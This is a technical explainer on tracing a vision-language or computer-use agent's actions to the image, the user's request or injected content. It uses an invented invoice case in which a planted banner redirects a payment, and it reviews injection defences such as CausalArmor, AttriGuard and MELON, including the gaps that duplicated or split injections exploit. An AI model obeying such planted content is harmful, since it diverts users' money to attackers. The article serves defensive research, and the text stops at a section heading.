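# Attributing the actions of vision-language agents to image, instruction or injected content

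## What a vision-language agent reads, and what it means for an input to drive an action

A vision-language agent is an AI system that takes images and text as input and then acts, by clicking, typing, calling software tools or moving a robot. A computer-use agent operates a desktop or web browser on someone's behalf, usually by looking at screenshots. When such an agent does something harmful or odd, an auditor wants to know why. The user may have asked for it, something legitimate on the screen may have called for it, or a third party may have planted an instruction where the agent would read it. Attribution means assigning responsibility for a particular action to parts of the input.

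Suppose a user has a supplier's invoice open in the browser and types "Pay this invoice". The invoice is for €1,240, payable to an account ending in 4471. In a banner placed above the invoice, an attacker claims that the payment details have changed and that the money should go to an account ending in 9026. The agent opens the bank's payment form, enters €1,240 and the account ending in 9026, and confirms. The task came from the user's text, the amount came from the invoice in the image, as it should have, and the account came from the attacker's banner, also in the image. Asking which input was responsible for "the payment" therefore combines three questions, about the task, the amount and the account.

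### One step of the agent

An agent works in a loop, which Anthropic describes in *Computer use tool*, its documentation for developers who build on its Claude models. The developer's program sends the model the user's task and a list of tools, including 17 for desktop work, such as taking a screenshot, clicking or typing. The model replies with one or more tool calls, for example a left click at a given pixel position. The program carries out the calls on the computer, adds the results to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The loop ends when the model replies without calling a tool.

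*Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, a study of how these agents fail, gives a compact formula for one step. In *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) the action at step $t$ is

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid I, h_t, o_t, R_t)$$

where $I$ is the user's instruction, $h_t$ the recent history (here up to three earlier screenshots with their actions), $o_t$ the current screenshot and $R_t$ anything the agent retrieves from a memory of earlier tasks. Agents without such a memory do without the last term. The symbol $\pi$ stands for the model, seen as a probability distribution over possible actions, and the tilde means that the agent samples from it. The same input can therefore produce different actions on different runs, so attribution has to deal in likelihoods. A working prompt also contains a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions and usually a description of the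 tools.

Screenshots take up a lot of room, so developers keep only a few in the agent's history. *ToolCUA* (2026), which trains an agent to mix clicks with tool calls, keeps at most the five most recent past screenshots and turns everything older into a written list of steps. *AutoGUIWorld* (2026) keeps screenshots for the latest five steps and only short descriptions of the actions for the five before them. Suppose the agent reads the banner at step 2, writes that it will use the account ending in 9026, and pays at step 9. By then the banner's screenshot is no longer in the input, but the attacker's number remains in text the agent wrote. An auditor who looks only at step 9 will see no sign that the number came from an attacker.

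Not all agents read pixels. *A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separates agents that parse a page's underlying code from agents that process screenshots, and describes several that combine the two. One common text format is the accessibility tree, which operating systems and browsers maintain for the screen-reading software that blind people use. It lists each element on the screen with its role (button, text box), name and state. *MCP-Driven Accessibility Tree Standardization for AI-Powered Screen Reader Agents* (Ramineni, Saksena and colleagues, 2026) notes that screenshots lose the role information, but that real trees are often incomplete, with unlabelled buttons and images. The same banner may therefore reach one agent as pixels, another as text, and a third as both.

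Text and images become more alike inside the model. The software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It usually also splits the screenshot into small patches, which an image encoder converts into vectors of the same length. Both kinds of vector go into one sequence, which the model's layers process together. The model then outputs an action token by token, such as the name of a tool, a pair of coordinates or a string to type. The user's request has no separate channel, so the word "Pay" is in the same sequence as the patches that show the invoice and the banner.

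### Modality, source and role

The question "was it the image or the text?" usually runs three questions together. Modality is the form in which content reaches the model, pixels or text. Source is who supplied it: the developer, the user or a third party. Role is what the content is there for, either as evidence about the world or as an instruction to carry out. The invoice case sorts like this:

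| Content | Modality | Source | Proper role | Effect on the payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pay this invoice" | text | user | instruction | set the task |
| €1,240 | image | third party (supplier) | evidence | set the amount |
| Account ending in 4471 | image | third party (supplier) | evidence | none |
| Banner with account ending in 9026 | image | third party (attacker) | evidence at most | set the account |

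The image drove the choice of account in this payment, but it would also have done so in a legitimate one, where there is no banner and the agent reads 4471 off the invoice. If the screen were blanked out in either case, the agent would have no account to pay. A finding about which modality drove an action can therefore be accurate and still not let an auditor tell a correct action from a hijacked one.

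Road signs pose the same problem for robots and cars. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue et al., 2026) describes three driving scenes that contain the same words, "TURN RIGHT". In the first, the sign directs the car around a roadblock. In the second, it is irrelevant to the car's task, and in the third, an attacker placed it to send the car off a cliff. The agent receives all three signs as pixels, with no information about where they came from. It can't safely ignore every sign, because it would hit the roadblock, or obey every sign, because it would drive off the cliff.

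Knowing the source helps only partly, since the supplier is as much a third party as the attacker. The invoice differs from the banner because the user's request referred to the invoice. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives images, quoted text and tool outputs no authority by default, and the model should treat any instructions in them as information. A user or developer can, however, delegate authority to such material. "Pay this invoice" plausibly delegates the amount and the payee to the invoice. Whether it delegates anything to a banner above the invoice depends on what the user meant, which the image alone can't establish.

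Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) similarly separates the parties whose instructions the model should give weight to (Anthropic, the businesses that deploy the model, and users) from "conversational inputs" such as documents and search results. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, the model should take into account that the email contains them, but not follow them for that reason alone.

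However, the distinction between evidence and instruction is clearer for commands than for facts. If the banner gave no order and only stated that the supplier's account now ends in 9026, an agent that treated the statement strictly as information, but believed it, would still pay the attacker.

Prompt injection attacks exploit all this. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) defines prompt injection as an attack in which low-privilege content usurps the authority of a higher-privilege role. In visual prompt injection, the planted content arrives as pixels. Developers try to mark the source of each stretch of input by tagging it as system, user, assistant or tool, but these tags are coarse. OpenAI's "user" label covers both what end users type and any other data a developer wants to give the model. In Anthropic's scheme, screenshots come back in a message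 labelled "user", inside a block that marks them as a tool result.

Models also don't reliably use the tags to identify who is speaking. Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activations, using the same neutral web text inside different tags so that the classifiers could learn only what the tags contribute. They then put a whole conversation inside user tags. The classifiers still identified passages written in the style of a model's private reasoning as reasoning, with an average probability of 85%, against 2% for user text. The model seems to infer who is speaking largely from writing style. The experiment used text, and a screenshot gives the model even less information about who is speaking, because one image contains the invoice, the banner and the browser's own buttons under a single label.

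Anthropic warns that instructions on webpages or in images may override the user's, and it runs classifiers over screenshots to flag likely injections. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's production models do not yet fully follow its rules. An auditor can use such rules to judge what an agent should have done with the banner, but not as evidence of what it did.

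### What "drove" means

An input drove an action if the action would have been absent, or less likely, had that input been different. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a method for diagnosing agent failures, rests on the same counterfactual idea. It tests whether a step caused an outcome by changing the step and checking whether the outcome changes. A resemblance between an input and an action suggests that the input drove the action but doesn't prove it. The number 9026 appears in both the banner and the payment, but if the user's list of saved payees also contained that account, the agent might have taken the number from there.

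The definition leaves some choices to the auditor, beginning with which aspect of the action needs explaining. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, give the example of an airline's customer-service agent that cancels a booking. The decision to call the cancellation tool rests on the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, while the booking number in the same call comes from the customer's original request. Their remedy is to make the auditor state the question in plain language, and then to compare the actual action with an alternative that lacks the aspect in question. (What they trace is the basis for an action in the visible record, which they distinguish from causes inside the model's computation.)

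In the invoice example, a different input explains each part of the action. The agent made a payment rather than none because of the user's request. It paid €1,240 rather than some other sum because of the invoice, and it paid the account ending in 9026 rather than the one ending in 4471 because of the banner.

"Different" also needs a precise meaning. An experimenter could delete the banner, replace it with a harmless advertisement, or change the account number in it. If the agent then pays the altered account number, that is good evidence that it took the number from the banner. Deleting the user's request may reveal little about the original run, because it leaves the agent without a task.

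Attribution also depends on which step is examined. *Causal Agent Replay* describes a support agent that reads a message with an embedded injection demanding a refund, looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the money and writes a confirmation. In the paper's analysis, blaming the call that issued the refund is a category error, because that call only executed a decision made in the previous step. The final click on "confirm" in the invoice case is similar. By then the form already contains the attacker's account, and removing the banner from the page would probably change nothing. The step to examine is the one at which the agent chose that account.

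Sometimes an agent's answer comes from nothing on the screen. Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026) report such a case in *EVIDENT*, a benchmark that checks whether agents' answers rest on what they saw. An agent had to find out what the health site WebMD says about burnout. It reached a page of loosely related search results, then confidently answered that WebMD recognises burnout as a real medical condition. That statement never appeared on the screen, and Nam and colleagues conclude that the model reconstructed it from what it had learned in training. A method that can only divide responsibility among the image, the user's instruction and injected content will miss this case or wrongly attribute the answer to one of those three.

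### Why there may be no single culprit

The payment to the attacker required both the user's request and the banner. The agent would have paid nobody without the request, and would have paid the account ending in 4471 without the banner. Each input therefore fully passes the counterfactual test. This does not imply that each is half responsible, because the test results for different inputs need not add up to one.

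Attribution is harder in the opposite arrangement, where the same content reaches the agent through two inputs. Suppose the agent receives both a screenshot and an accessibility tree, and the banner appears in both. If the banner is removed from only one of them, the agent can still read the account in the other. When either copy is enough to drive the action, removing them one at a time makes it look as if neither matters, and only removing both reveals the banner's effect. This can happen with any agent that reads the screen in two formats. In such cases, there is no single answer to whether the image or the text drove the action, although the attacker is clearly responsible.

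Causal theory has tools for such cases. *AUDITA* (2026), a system for investigating harm in groups of interacting agents, first discards candidates whose effect never reached the outcome, such as a second planted banner on a page the agent never opened. It then applies a definition of actual cause that originated with Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Roughly, a set of factors caused an outcome if changing them, possibly while holding some other factors at their actual values, would have prevented it, and no smaller set would have sufficed. Each candidate gets a degree of responsibility, classically $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other factors that must be changed before the outcome depends on that candidate.

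In the case with two copies of the banner, the payment to the attacker depends on the user's request without any other change, so $k=0$ and the request scores 1. The copies in the screenshot and the tree each matter only once the other is removed, so $k=1$ and each scores 1/2. The total is 2. *AUDITA* states that these degrees need not sum to one, because each measures responsibility for the whole outcome rather than a share of it. The exact calculation takes far more computation as incidents grow, so *AUDITA* runs it on limited slices of them.

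In that example, the user's input gets the highest score, even though the user did nothing wrong. Counterfactual dependence identifies which inputs made a difference, but an auditor still has to know who supplied each input and what authority it had.

Researchers disagree about where to start when attributing an agent's action to its inputs. The most direct proposal is to rerun the agent with an input removed or altered and see whether it still takes the action. Others calculate how much the image, the text and the interaction between them each contributed to the model's decision. Some examine the model's internal activations or treat its written reasoning as evidence of why it acted. Still others prefer to record where each piece of content came from as it enters the system, so that nobody has to reconstruct the source afterwards.

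## The case for rerunning the agent with an input removed

Most defences against injected content judge whether the text an agent reads looks malicious. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, consider this the wrong question, because an attacker can always find new wording, and ask instead why the agent made a particular tool call. They describe a planted text that resembles an ordinary office procedure, requiring someone to send all chat messages to an outside address whenever a new colleague joins. It contains no order to ignore the user, and it got past PromptArmor, a defence that uses a language model to find and delete injected instructions. The effect is easier to spot than the wording, since nothing in the user's request would have led the agent to send those messages. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026) had taken a similar view in *CausalArmor* a month earlier, in February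 2026.

Both groups built defences that check an action just before the agent carries it out. An auditor could run the same checks after an incident if someone saved what the agent saw. Both groups test on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, chat, travel and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in material such as emails, files and web pages. Below, the attack success rate is the share of test scenarios in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

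### Scoring each input

CausalArmor runs its check only when the agent proposes an action with serious effects, such as sending a message or writing a file. The software separates the user's request from trusted material, such as the system prompt, and from untrusted spans, one for each tool result. It then runs a leave-one-out test on the request and on every span:

$$\Delta_X(Y) = \log P(Y \mid C) - \log P(Y \mid C \setminus X)$$

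Here $Y$ is the proposed action, $C$ is the agent's full input, and $C \setminus X$ is that input with $X$ removed. A score of 0 means removing $X$ doesn't change the probability of the action. With natural logarithms, a score of 3 means the action is about 20 times as likely with $X$ as without it.

A long action consists of many tokens, each with its own probability, so these differences tend to grow with length. Kim and colleagues divide each score by the number of tokens in $Y$ and write the result as $\bar\Delta$. They flag an untrusted span $S$ if

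$$\bar\Delta_S > \bar\Delta_U - \tau$$

where $U$ is the user's request and $\tau$ is a margin that the operator sets. At the default of $\tau = 0$, the software flags a span when it supports the action more than the request does. A larger margin flags more spans, until eventually it flags everything. The rule compares two scores because a low score for the request proves little by itself. A confused agent can lose track of the request without anybody attacking it.

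Companies that sell access to large models usually don't reveal the probabilities this formula needs. CausalArmor gets them from a smaller stand-in, Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, which scores all the versions in one batch. To support this substitution, Kim and colleagues cite an earlier finding that leave-one-out scores from models that differ tenfold in size correlate at 0.94. In their own trials with Gemini 3 Pro as the agent, stand-ins with more than 12 billion parameters stopped almost all attacks. That is good enough for blocking attacks, but less satisfactory for an audit, which would explain one model's action by how a different model responds when an input is removed.

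Once the software has flagged a span, another model rewrites it to remove instructions and keep the facts. The software also blanks out everything the agent wrote in its reasoning after the first flagged span, and the agent then chooses its action again. In one example, a user asks a banking agent to follow the instructions in a landlord's letter, which announces a rent increase but also contains an attacker's demand for an unrelated transfer. Cleaning the letter did not stop the transfer, because the agent had already written in its reasoning that it needed to send the money. When the software blanked out the reasoning too, the agent returned to the rent task. On average, attacks succeeded in 0.29% of scenarios when the reasoning was blanked out and 1.75% when it was not. An agent's reasoning can hold a second copy of the injected content, so a rerun that removes only the original may understate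 its influence.

The AgentDojo ranges cover three types of attack. DoomArena is a harder benchmark of 115 online-shop tasks, in which an attacking model reads the conversation and changes the shop's product database based on what it reads.

| Agent and benchmark | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, CausalArmor | Harmless tasks completed, undefended | Harmless tasks completed, CausalArmor |
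|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, AgentDojo | 7.1–32.5% | 0.4–0.6% | 53.6% | 56.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, AgentDojo | 2.3–19.0% | 0–0.5% | 89.4% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, AgentDojo | 5.1–8.9% | 0–0.1% | 92.8% | 86.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, DoomArena | 88.9% | 3.7% | 73.6% | 71.0% |

The DoomArena result is the most impressive, because the attacker there adapts to the conversation. However, the defence interferes with harmless tasks more than the paper's summary suggests. On AgentDojo, the two stronger agents completed six or seven percentage points fewer of these tasks with the defence on. The defence is fairly fast, adding 22% to 30% to the running time of harmless AgentDojo tasks, whereas an agent using DRIFT, a rival defence that checks every step, took about five times as long as an undefended agent.

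Kim and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the probability that an attack succeeds, $T \cdot |\mathcal{Y}_{\text{mal}}| \cdot e^{-(\beta+\gamma)}$. Here $T$ is the number of steps and $|\mathcal{Y}_{\text{mal}}|$ is the number of malicious actions available. $\beta$ measures how strongly the agent prefers the right action when the cleaned spans are absent, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the cleaned spans favour the right action over a malicious one. The proof assumes that both are positive, and therefore that the cleaning worked. It doesn't establish that the scores picked out the right span.

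### The invoice in numbers

In the original invoice case, the agent would have paid nobody if the user had not asked. Imagine a bolder banner, which directly orders a transfer of €1,240 to the account ending in 9026. These invented probabilities are for exactly that payment:

| What the agent sees | Probability of the payment | Score of the removed input |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.90 | – |
| Everything except the user's request | 0.85 | 0.06 |
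| Everything except the banner | 0.02 | 3.81 |

The request's score is $\ln 0.90 - \ln 0.85 = 0.06$, and the banner's is $\ln 0.90 - \ln 0.02 = 3.81$. CausalArmor flags the banner because its score is far higher than the request's. If the payment call is 20 tokens long, normalisation reduces the scores to 0.003 and 0.19 but keeps their order. The user did ask for a payment, but this agent would almost certainly have made the attacker's payment without that request.

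### Weakening the content instead of deleting it

Deletion is crude when a page contains facts that the agent needs. Deleting the invoice, for instance, would stop a legitimate payment as well. AttriGuard instead rewrites untrusted content so that it keeps its facts but loses its force as a command. He and colleagues define the quantity they are after as

$$\log p(c) - \log p^{(0)}(c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the probability of tool call $c$ given the content as it stands, and $p^{(0)}(c)$ its probability if the content could only inform the agent and not steer it. This has the same form as CausalArmor's score, with weakened content in place of missing content.

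A language model weakens the text in up to three stages. It first turns code-like structures, which can resemble tool calls, into ordinary prose. It then turns commands into descriptions, so an order to send a report becomes a neutral remark that the text calls for one. Finally, it removes claims that one action must be done before another. AttriGuard normally uses the first two stages. With the first alone, attacks on an agent built on GPT-4.1 mini succeeded in 12.2% of scenarios, and adding the second reduced this to 0%.

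The rerun works one step at a time. Suppose the agent has taken eight actions and proposes a ninth. The software keeps those eight actions unchanged, replaces everything the tools returned with the weakened version, and has the same model generate the next action. If a second agent ran freely from the start, it might look things up in a different order, and by step nine the two runs could differ for reasons unrelated to the planted text.

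AttriGuard then compares the proposed call with the rerun and blocks the call if the rerun doesn't use the same tool. If the arguments also match, ignoring formatting, it allows the call. If the tool is the same but the arguments differ, another language model compares the two calls in light of the user's task. For instance, it should allow a reworded summary but not a new recipient. The agent completed 70.6% of harmless tasks with this looser comparison and 64.7% under a strict match. Allowed calls run with their original arguments, so errors in the weakened text don't carry over into real actions.

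On AgentDojo, AttriGuard stopped every attack in tests with four models and four fixed types of attack. In some of these tests, undefended agents did what the attacker wanted in more than 75% of scenarios. He et al. report a loss of about 3% on harmless tasks, although an agent built on Llama 3.3 70B did roughly 20% worse on travel tasks. The method used about twice as many tokens and took about three times as long.

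On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, attacks still succeeded in 17.0% to 51.6% of scenarios on average, depending on the model. He and colleagues explain that this benchmark counts any use of certain sensitive tools as a successful attack, even when the user asked for it.

Fixed attacks are also a lenient test, because a real attacker can study the defence. Another trial used an automated attacker that had information about how each defence worked and which calls it had blocked, and could make 200 attempts at each of 61 scenarios. With Gemini 2.5 as the agent, the attacker succeeded in 6.6% of scenarios against AttriGuard, which used all three stages of weakening here, and in 29.5% to 82.0% against three other defences. The 6.6% figure is imprecise because it represents only four scenarios, but the gap is large. Allowing 500 attempts produced no further successes against AttriGuard.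 The trial did not include CausalArmor, so the two methods have not been compared against this kind of attacker.

The successful attacks all aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. An agent looking for information might well do that anyway, so the planted text could be a mild hint rather than a command. Attribution gets harder as the attacker's aim gets closer to something the user's task might involve.

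### Removing the user's request

Removing the user's request can also reveal the bold banner's influence, if the payment remains almost as likely. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier defence, is based on the idea that a hijacked agent no longer depends on what the user wanted. It runs the model a second time with everything the tools returned, but replaces the user's task with a neutral one, roughly "summarise this, and follow any instructions in it". If the agent's real tool call closely resembles one from this second run, MELON stops the agent.

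The second run has no user task to finish, so it often reaches the attacker's task before the original run does. MELON therefore keeps a list of all the second run's earlier tool calls to compare with the original run's. MELON compares only tool calls because two runs can make the same transfer but describe it differently. Comparing the accompanying text as well raised attack success from 0.95% to 17.33%.

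With GPT-4o as the agent, MELON reduced the average attack success rate from 16.06% of scenarios to 0.24%. The share of harmless tasks completed also fell, from 80.4% to 68.0%. An attacker who knows the method succeeds much more often, and MELON failed in 82.0% of scenarios in the adaptive trial.

Each time a tool returns something, *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) restores the agent's state and reruns the agent under four conditions that change the user's request and the tool content separately. The main comparison keeps the request the same and cleans the tool content. The method also combines results from neighbouring steps, because injected content can gain influence gradually. On AgentDojo, with three models, the paper reports no successful attacks and false alarms on 2.1% to 5.2% of harmless tasks.

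### Two copies can hide each other

If a second banner identical to the bold one is added, the payment still has a probability of 0.90. Removing either banner leaves 0.88, because the agent can read the other. Each banner therefore scores $\ln 0.90 - \ln 0.88 = 0.02$, which is less than the request's 0.06. CausalArmor's default rule flags neither banner, even though the attack is no weaker than before.

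If the operator tries a larger margin, they can't pick the right value without already knowing which passages are harmless. Before normalisation, a margin of 0.04 catches both banners in this example, but a margin of 0.06 also flags every harmless passage on the page.

Computer-use agents produce repeated copies of the same content even without an attacker. A banner that stays on the screen appears in every screenshot in the agent's history, and some agents keep five or more screenshots. If each screenshot counts as one tool result, removing one leaves the banner in all the others.

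One solution is to remove inputs in groups. Removing both banners together lowers the probability to 0.02, and the pair gets the full score of 3.81. But it is hard to know which inputs to group, because ten pieces of content form 1,023 possible groups, including 45 pairs, and each group needs its own rerun or score. AttriGuard avoids this search by weakening all untrusted content at once, so that no copy is left at full strength to drive the action. It can therefore show that something in the content drove the action, but not which passage did.

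Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ActGuard*, point out that removing one passage at a time underestimates the influence of repeated injections, so they merge near-identical passages before testing. In their trials, adding copies of a planted text did not raise attack success, though the agent finished fewer of the user's tasks. They credit repeated checking as well as merging, since a copy that escapes one check can trigger another at a later action. But merging depends on comparing texts, so a banner in a screenshot would match the same text in an accessibility tree only after software had extracted the words from the image.

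An auditor can also take out all third-party content and put each piece back on its own. If the payment has a probability of 0.02 with everything out and 0.88 with either banner back in, each banner scores 3.78 and the copies no longer hide each other's effect. But this approach misses an attack that splits an instruction into two halves, neither of which works alone. Ordinary removal would catch that attack, because taking out either half stops the payment.

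Kim and colleagues discuss split attacks but are not very worried about them. They argue that some passage has to turn the preparation into a command, and that removing that passage will have a large effect. This seems right for fragments, but it doesn't help with copies, since each one contains the whole command. For influence spread over several passages, they suggest future tests on groups of inputs, including approximations to the Shapley value.

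### When only the account number changes

Some attacks make the agent use a tool the task doesn't need. Others change only an argument, such as an account number, in a tool call the user wanted. He et al. consider argument attacks harder to stop, because limiting which tools the agent can use doesn't help.

The original invoice attack is of this kind, because its banner only redirects a payment that the user requested. If the probability of the payment without the request is 0.01 rather than 0.85, the request scores 4.50. The banner still scores 3.81, so CausalArmor's default rule lets the banner through because the request has the higher score. Both scores are correct, but comparing them is a mistake, because the request explains why a payment is made and the banner explains where it goes.

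It works better to compare the payment to 9026 with the payment to 4471, in line with the advice of Liu and colleagues to name the alternative. Suppose the probabilities of the two payments are as follows:

| What the agent sees | Pays 9026 | Pays 4471 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Everything except the request | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Everything except the banner | 0.02 | 0.90 |

Without the request, both payments become rare, but a payment to 9026 remains ten times as likely as one to 4471, so the request scores 0 on the choice of account. Without the banner, 4471 becomes 45 times as likely as 9026, so the banner scores $\ln(10 \times 45) = 6.11$ and clearly determined the account.

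ActGuard uses a contrast like this for the choice of tool. At every step, the agent also predicts which tools it will probably need next. If it then picks a different tool, the software removes passages one by one and measures how much less likely that tool becomes relative to the expected one. Without this contrast, the attack success rate on a set of daily-life tasks rose from 3.0% to 6.5%.

For arguments, Wang and colleagues use a text search instead of removing inputs. They search earlier tool results for the argument's text, such as the account number, and pass the matching passages to a language model that decides whether they contain an injection. Without this check, attack success rose to 24.5%. But because the check looks for similar text rather than testing what the agent would do without a passage, it can point to a passage that the agent never used. They also instruct the judging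 model to treat a passage giving an account for a bill the user wants to pay as a normal payment detail, so a banner that merely states a new account number might well pass as one.

### When the user hands over the decision

Every method here has difficulty with requests to act on outside content, such as "Pay this invoice," where the invoice specifies the recipient. MELON raised false alarms on 9 of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks, and all nine involved requests of this kind. In one, the user asked the agent to pay a bill that specified a transfer to a named account. The second run, which was supposed to follow any instructions it found, made the same transfer and triggered the alarm.

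Zhu and colleagues argue that these alarms are justified because a user who lets unverified content decide is taking a real risk. That is a reasonable warning to users, but it is the wrong answer to an auditor's question, because there was no attacker and the agent did what the user wanted.

He et al. exclude the clearest cases of delegation from their tests. If a user asks an agent to complete a to-do list that an attacker can edit, the attacker only has to add an item. They removed 4 of 96 user tasks and 62 of 944 combinations of task and attack as out of scope, mostly because they involved delegation or attacks that work through text alone, so AttriGuard's 0% result doesn't cover these cases.

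They do keep cases of partial delegation, where the content is allowed to decide one thing but the attacker wants something else. The invoice case is harder because the attacker wants to control the choice of account, which is exactly what the user delegated. After weakening, the original banner might read "The text states that the payment details have changed to an account ending in 9026." An agent that believes this will still pay that account. The proposed call then also appears in the rerun, so AttriGuard would probably allow it.

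He and colleagues say that in such cases the attribution is correct but can't establish that the delegated content is authentic. This is a serious weakness in a guard that has to allow or block a payment. An auditor is better placed, because they can still trace the choice to the banner by comparing the two accounts, then ask separately whether the user had authorised the banner to determine that choice.

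### One rerun is a small sample

The agent picks actions partly at random, so a call can be missing from a rerun by chance. Setting the model's temperature to 0, which is meant to make it always choose the most likely output, doesn't fully solve this. He et al. set the temperature to 0 and fixed the random seeds, but still saw occasional differences between runs. They attributed these mainly to providers sending requests to different model versions or hardware.

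Small error rates add up in long tasks. If each legitimate call has a 1% chance of failing AttriGuard's check, and the failures are independent, a task with 18 calls has about a 17% chance of at least one wrongful block. The travel tasks in AgentDojo need up to 18 calls. He and colleagues attribute the large drop with Llama 3.3 70B to this kind of instability.

An auditor needs more reruns to detect a smaller effect. Ten runs with the bold banner and ten without would normally be enough to tell 0.90 from 0.02. Telling 0.90 from 0.88, as in the case with two banners, takes about 2,000 runs of each version before the difference reaches twice its standard error. Reading the probabilities directly avoids these repeated runs, which is a good argument for CausalArmor's stand-in model despite its drawbacks.

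Zhu and colleagues propose a different remedy, which is to repeat the second run with several neutral tasks and average the results. They use Hoeffding's inequality, a bound on averages of independent trials, to prove that the error rate falls exponentially as the number of tasks grows. But the trials may not be independent, since the same model reads the same content every time, so the real gain is probably smaller.

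### Text results, not screenshots

All five papers test on AgentDojo, whose tools return text, and none of their benchmark trials used screenshots. Zhu and colleagues considered a benchmark for agents that look at web pages but excluded it because attempts to redirect GPT-4o through images alone succeeded only 1% of the time. Kim and colleagues used a text-only part of DoomArena and list multimodal material as future work.

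The logic of removal should also apply to pixels, but much of the implementation would need rebuilding. In text, each tool result has a known beginning and end. A screenshot puts everything into one tool result, so someone would have to find the untrusted region and decide what to replace it with. AttriGuard's rewriting also requires text, but a planted button may influence the agent through its size, colour or position.

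Computer-use agents also act differently from text agents. CausalArmor checks only tools that the operator has marked as serious. A text agent has a separate tool for sending money, but a computer-use agent sends money by clicking, with the same tool it uses to close a window. AttriGuard's comparison starts by matching tool names, which would reveal little when almost every call is a click or typing. The comparison would then depend on coordinates, but two clicks ten pixels apart may land on the same button, or one may confirm the payment and the other cancel it.

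## The case for dividing a decision into image, text and joint shares

Removing one input at a time hides the effect of duplicate banners, and putting inputs back one at a time misses an attack split into two halves. The Shapley value, a tool from game theory, handles both. A part's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that part is added, taken over every possible order of adding the parts. With the two identical bold banners, whichever is added first raises the log-probability of the payment by 3.78, and the other raises it by 0.02. Each banner therefore gets the average, 1.90, whereas the leave-one-out test gave it 0.02. Two half-instructions would also split the credit equally, since the payment becomes likely only when the second half is added, whichever half that is.

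The same averaging works for whole modalities. An auditor can then say what share of a decision came from the image, what share from the text and, with newer methods, what share needed both.

### A text share and an image share

An early version gave every word token and every image patch its own Shapley value. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, hid words behind a mask token and patches behind black pixels, then measured how the model's output changed. With $p$ tokens and patches there are $2^p$ combinations, so they sampled $2p+1$ of them. They then added up the absolute values within each modality:

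$$\text{text share} = \frac{\sum_{\text{text}} |\phi_j|}{\sum_{\text{text}} |\phi_j| + \sum_{\text{image}} |\phi_j|}$$

where $\phi_j$ is the Shapley value of part $j$. The image share is the remainder.

Earlier researchers had measured how much accuracy a model lost without its image or its text, and they disagreed about which mattered more. Parcalabescu and Frank objected that accuracy is a poor measure of reliance when the model is wrong, because it may have relied heavily on the image and misread it. This matters for audits, which usually start from an action that went wrong. On a benchmark of captions with small mistakes, the average text share was 42% for LXMERT, 51% for CLIP and 56% to 62% for four versions of ALBEF. These models are old, but the result shows that some vision-language models rely more on the image and others more on the text.

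Taking absolute values hides the direction of each contribution. Suppose the patches showing the attacker's banner contribute +2 to a payment to the account ending in 9026, the patches showing the real account number contribute −2, and the user's request contributes +1. The image's net contribution is zero, but its share is 4/5. Parcalabescu and Frank chose absolute values because they wanted to know whether a model uses a token at all. An auditor also needs to know that half of the image's share came from patches that counted against the payment.

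Absolute values also can't cancel, so small estimation errors add up as the number of pieces grows. To keep the comparison fair, Parcalabescu and Frank cut the image into about as many patches as there were text tokens, usually 16. Under the same rule, a screenshot of a bank's website next to the request "Pay this invoice" would need far coarser patches, which couldn't separate the banner from the invoice.

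Dividing a decision into only image and text shares leaves no place for effects that need both modalities. In *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of heat maps that score each part of an image and a caption separately.

### Four combinations

In *Which Modality Decides?*, Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep the joint effect of image and text separate from their individual effects. Their method, Counterfactual Modality Attribution, creates a replacement image and a replacement text, then scores the model's original decision under all four combinations of original and replacement. The score is the log-odds of the decision, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is its probability.

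Imagine that the user writes "Pay this invoice, and update the supplier's bank details if they have changed." The attacker's banner claims that they have changed. The agent has to click either "Update" or "Keep", and it clicks "Update". With invented scores, the four combinations might look like this:

| What the agent sees | Score for "Update" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither original | −2 | 12% |
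| Original image only | 1 | 73% |
| Original text only | −1 | 27% |
| Both originals | 3 | 95% |

The image term is the gain from restoring the image alone, $1-(-2)=3$. The text term is $-1-(-2)=1$. The interaction is whatever the two terms fail to explain when both originals are present:

$$3 - 1 - (-1) + (-2) = 1$$

The three terms add up to 5, the whole difference between the first row and the last. Their shares are 60% image, 20% text and 20% interaction. The interaction is easy to interpret here because the request made the update conditional and, according to the banner, the condition held.

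Ordinary Shapley values split the interaction in half, which gives 3.5 for the image and 1.5 for the text, or 70% and 30%. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses this two-way split to put its scores for individual image and text tokens on a common scale. This is convenient for ranking tokens, but a reader can't tell from the 30% that a third of it depended on the banner.

Hasić and colleagues make their replacements with diffusion models, which learn to produce realistic images or text by reversing a gradual corruption of real examples. The models propose edits, and a search selects those that make the original decision less likely. It accepts an edited pair if the decision flips and stays flipped when the software adds noise to the image and reconstructs it several times. Among accepted pairs, it gives priority to small edits, and it averages the scores over the pairs it keeps. If nothing flips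 the decision, it uses the best attempt and marks the search as unsuccessful. The search requires the model's score for each option but no access to its internals, and takes 45 to 71 seconds per input on one GPU. That would be too slow for approving every click but is acceptable after an incident.

### Is this share unusual for this model?

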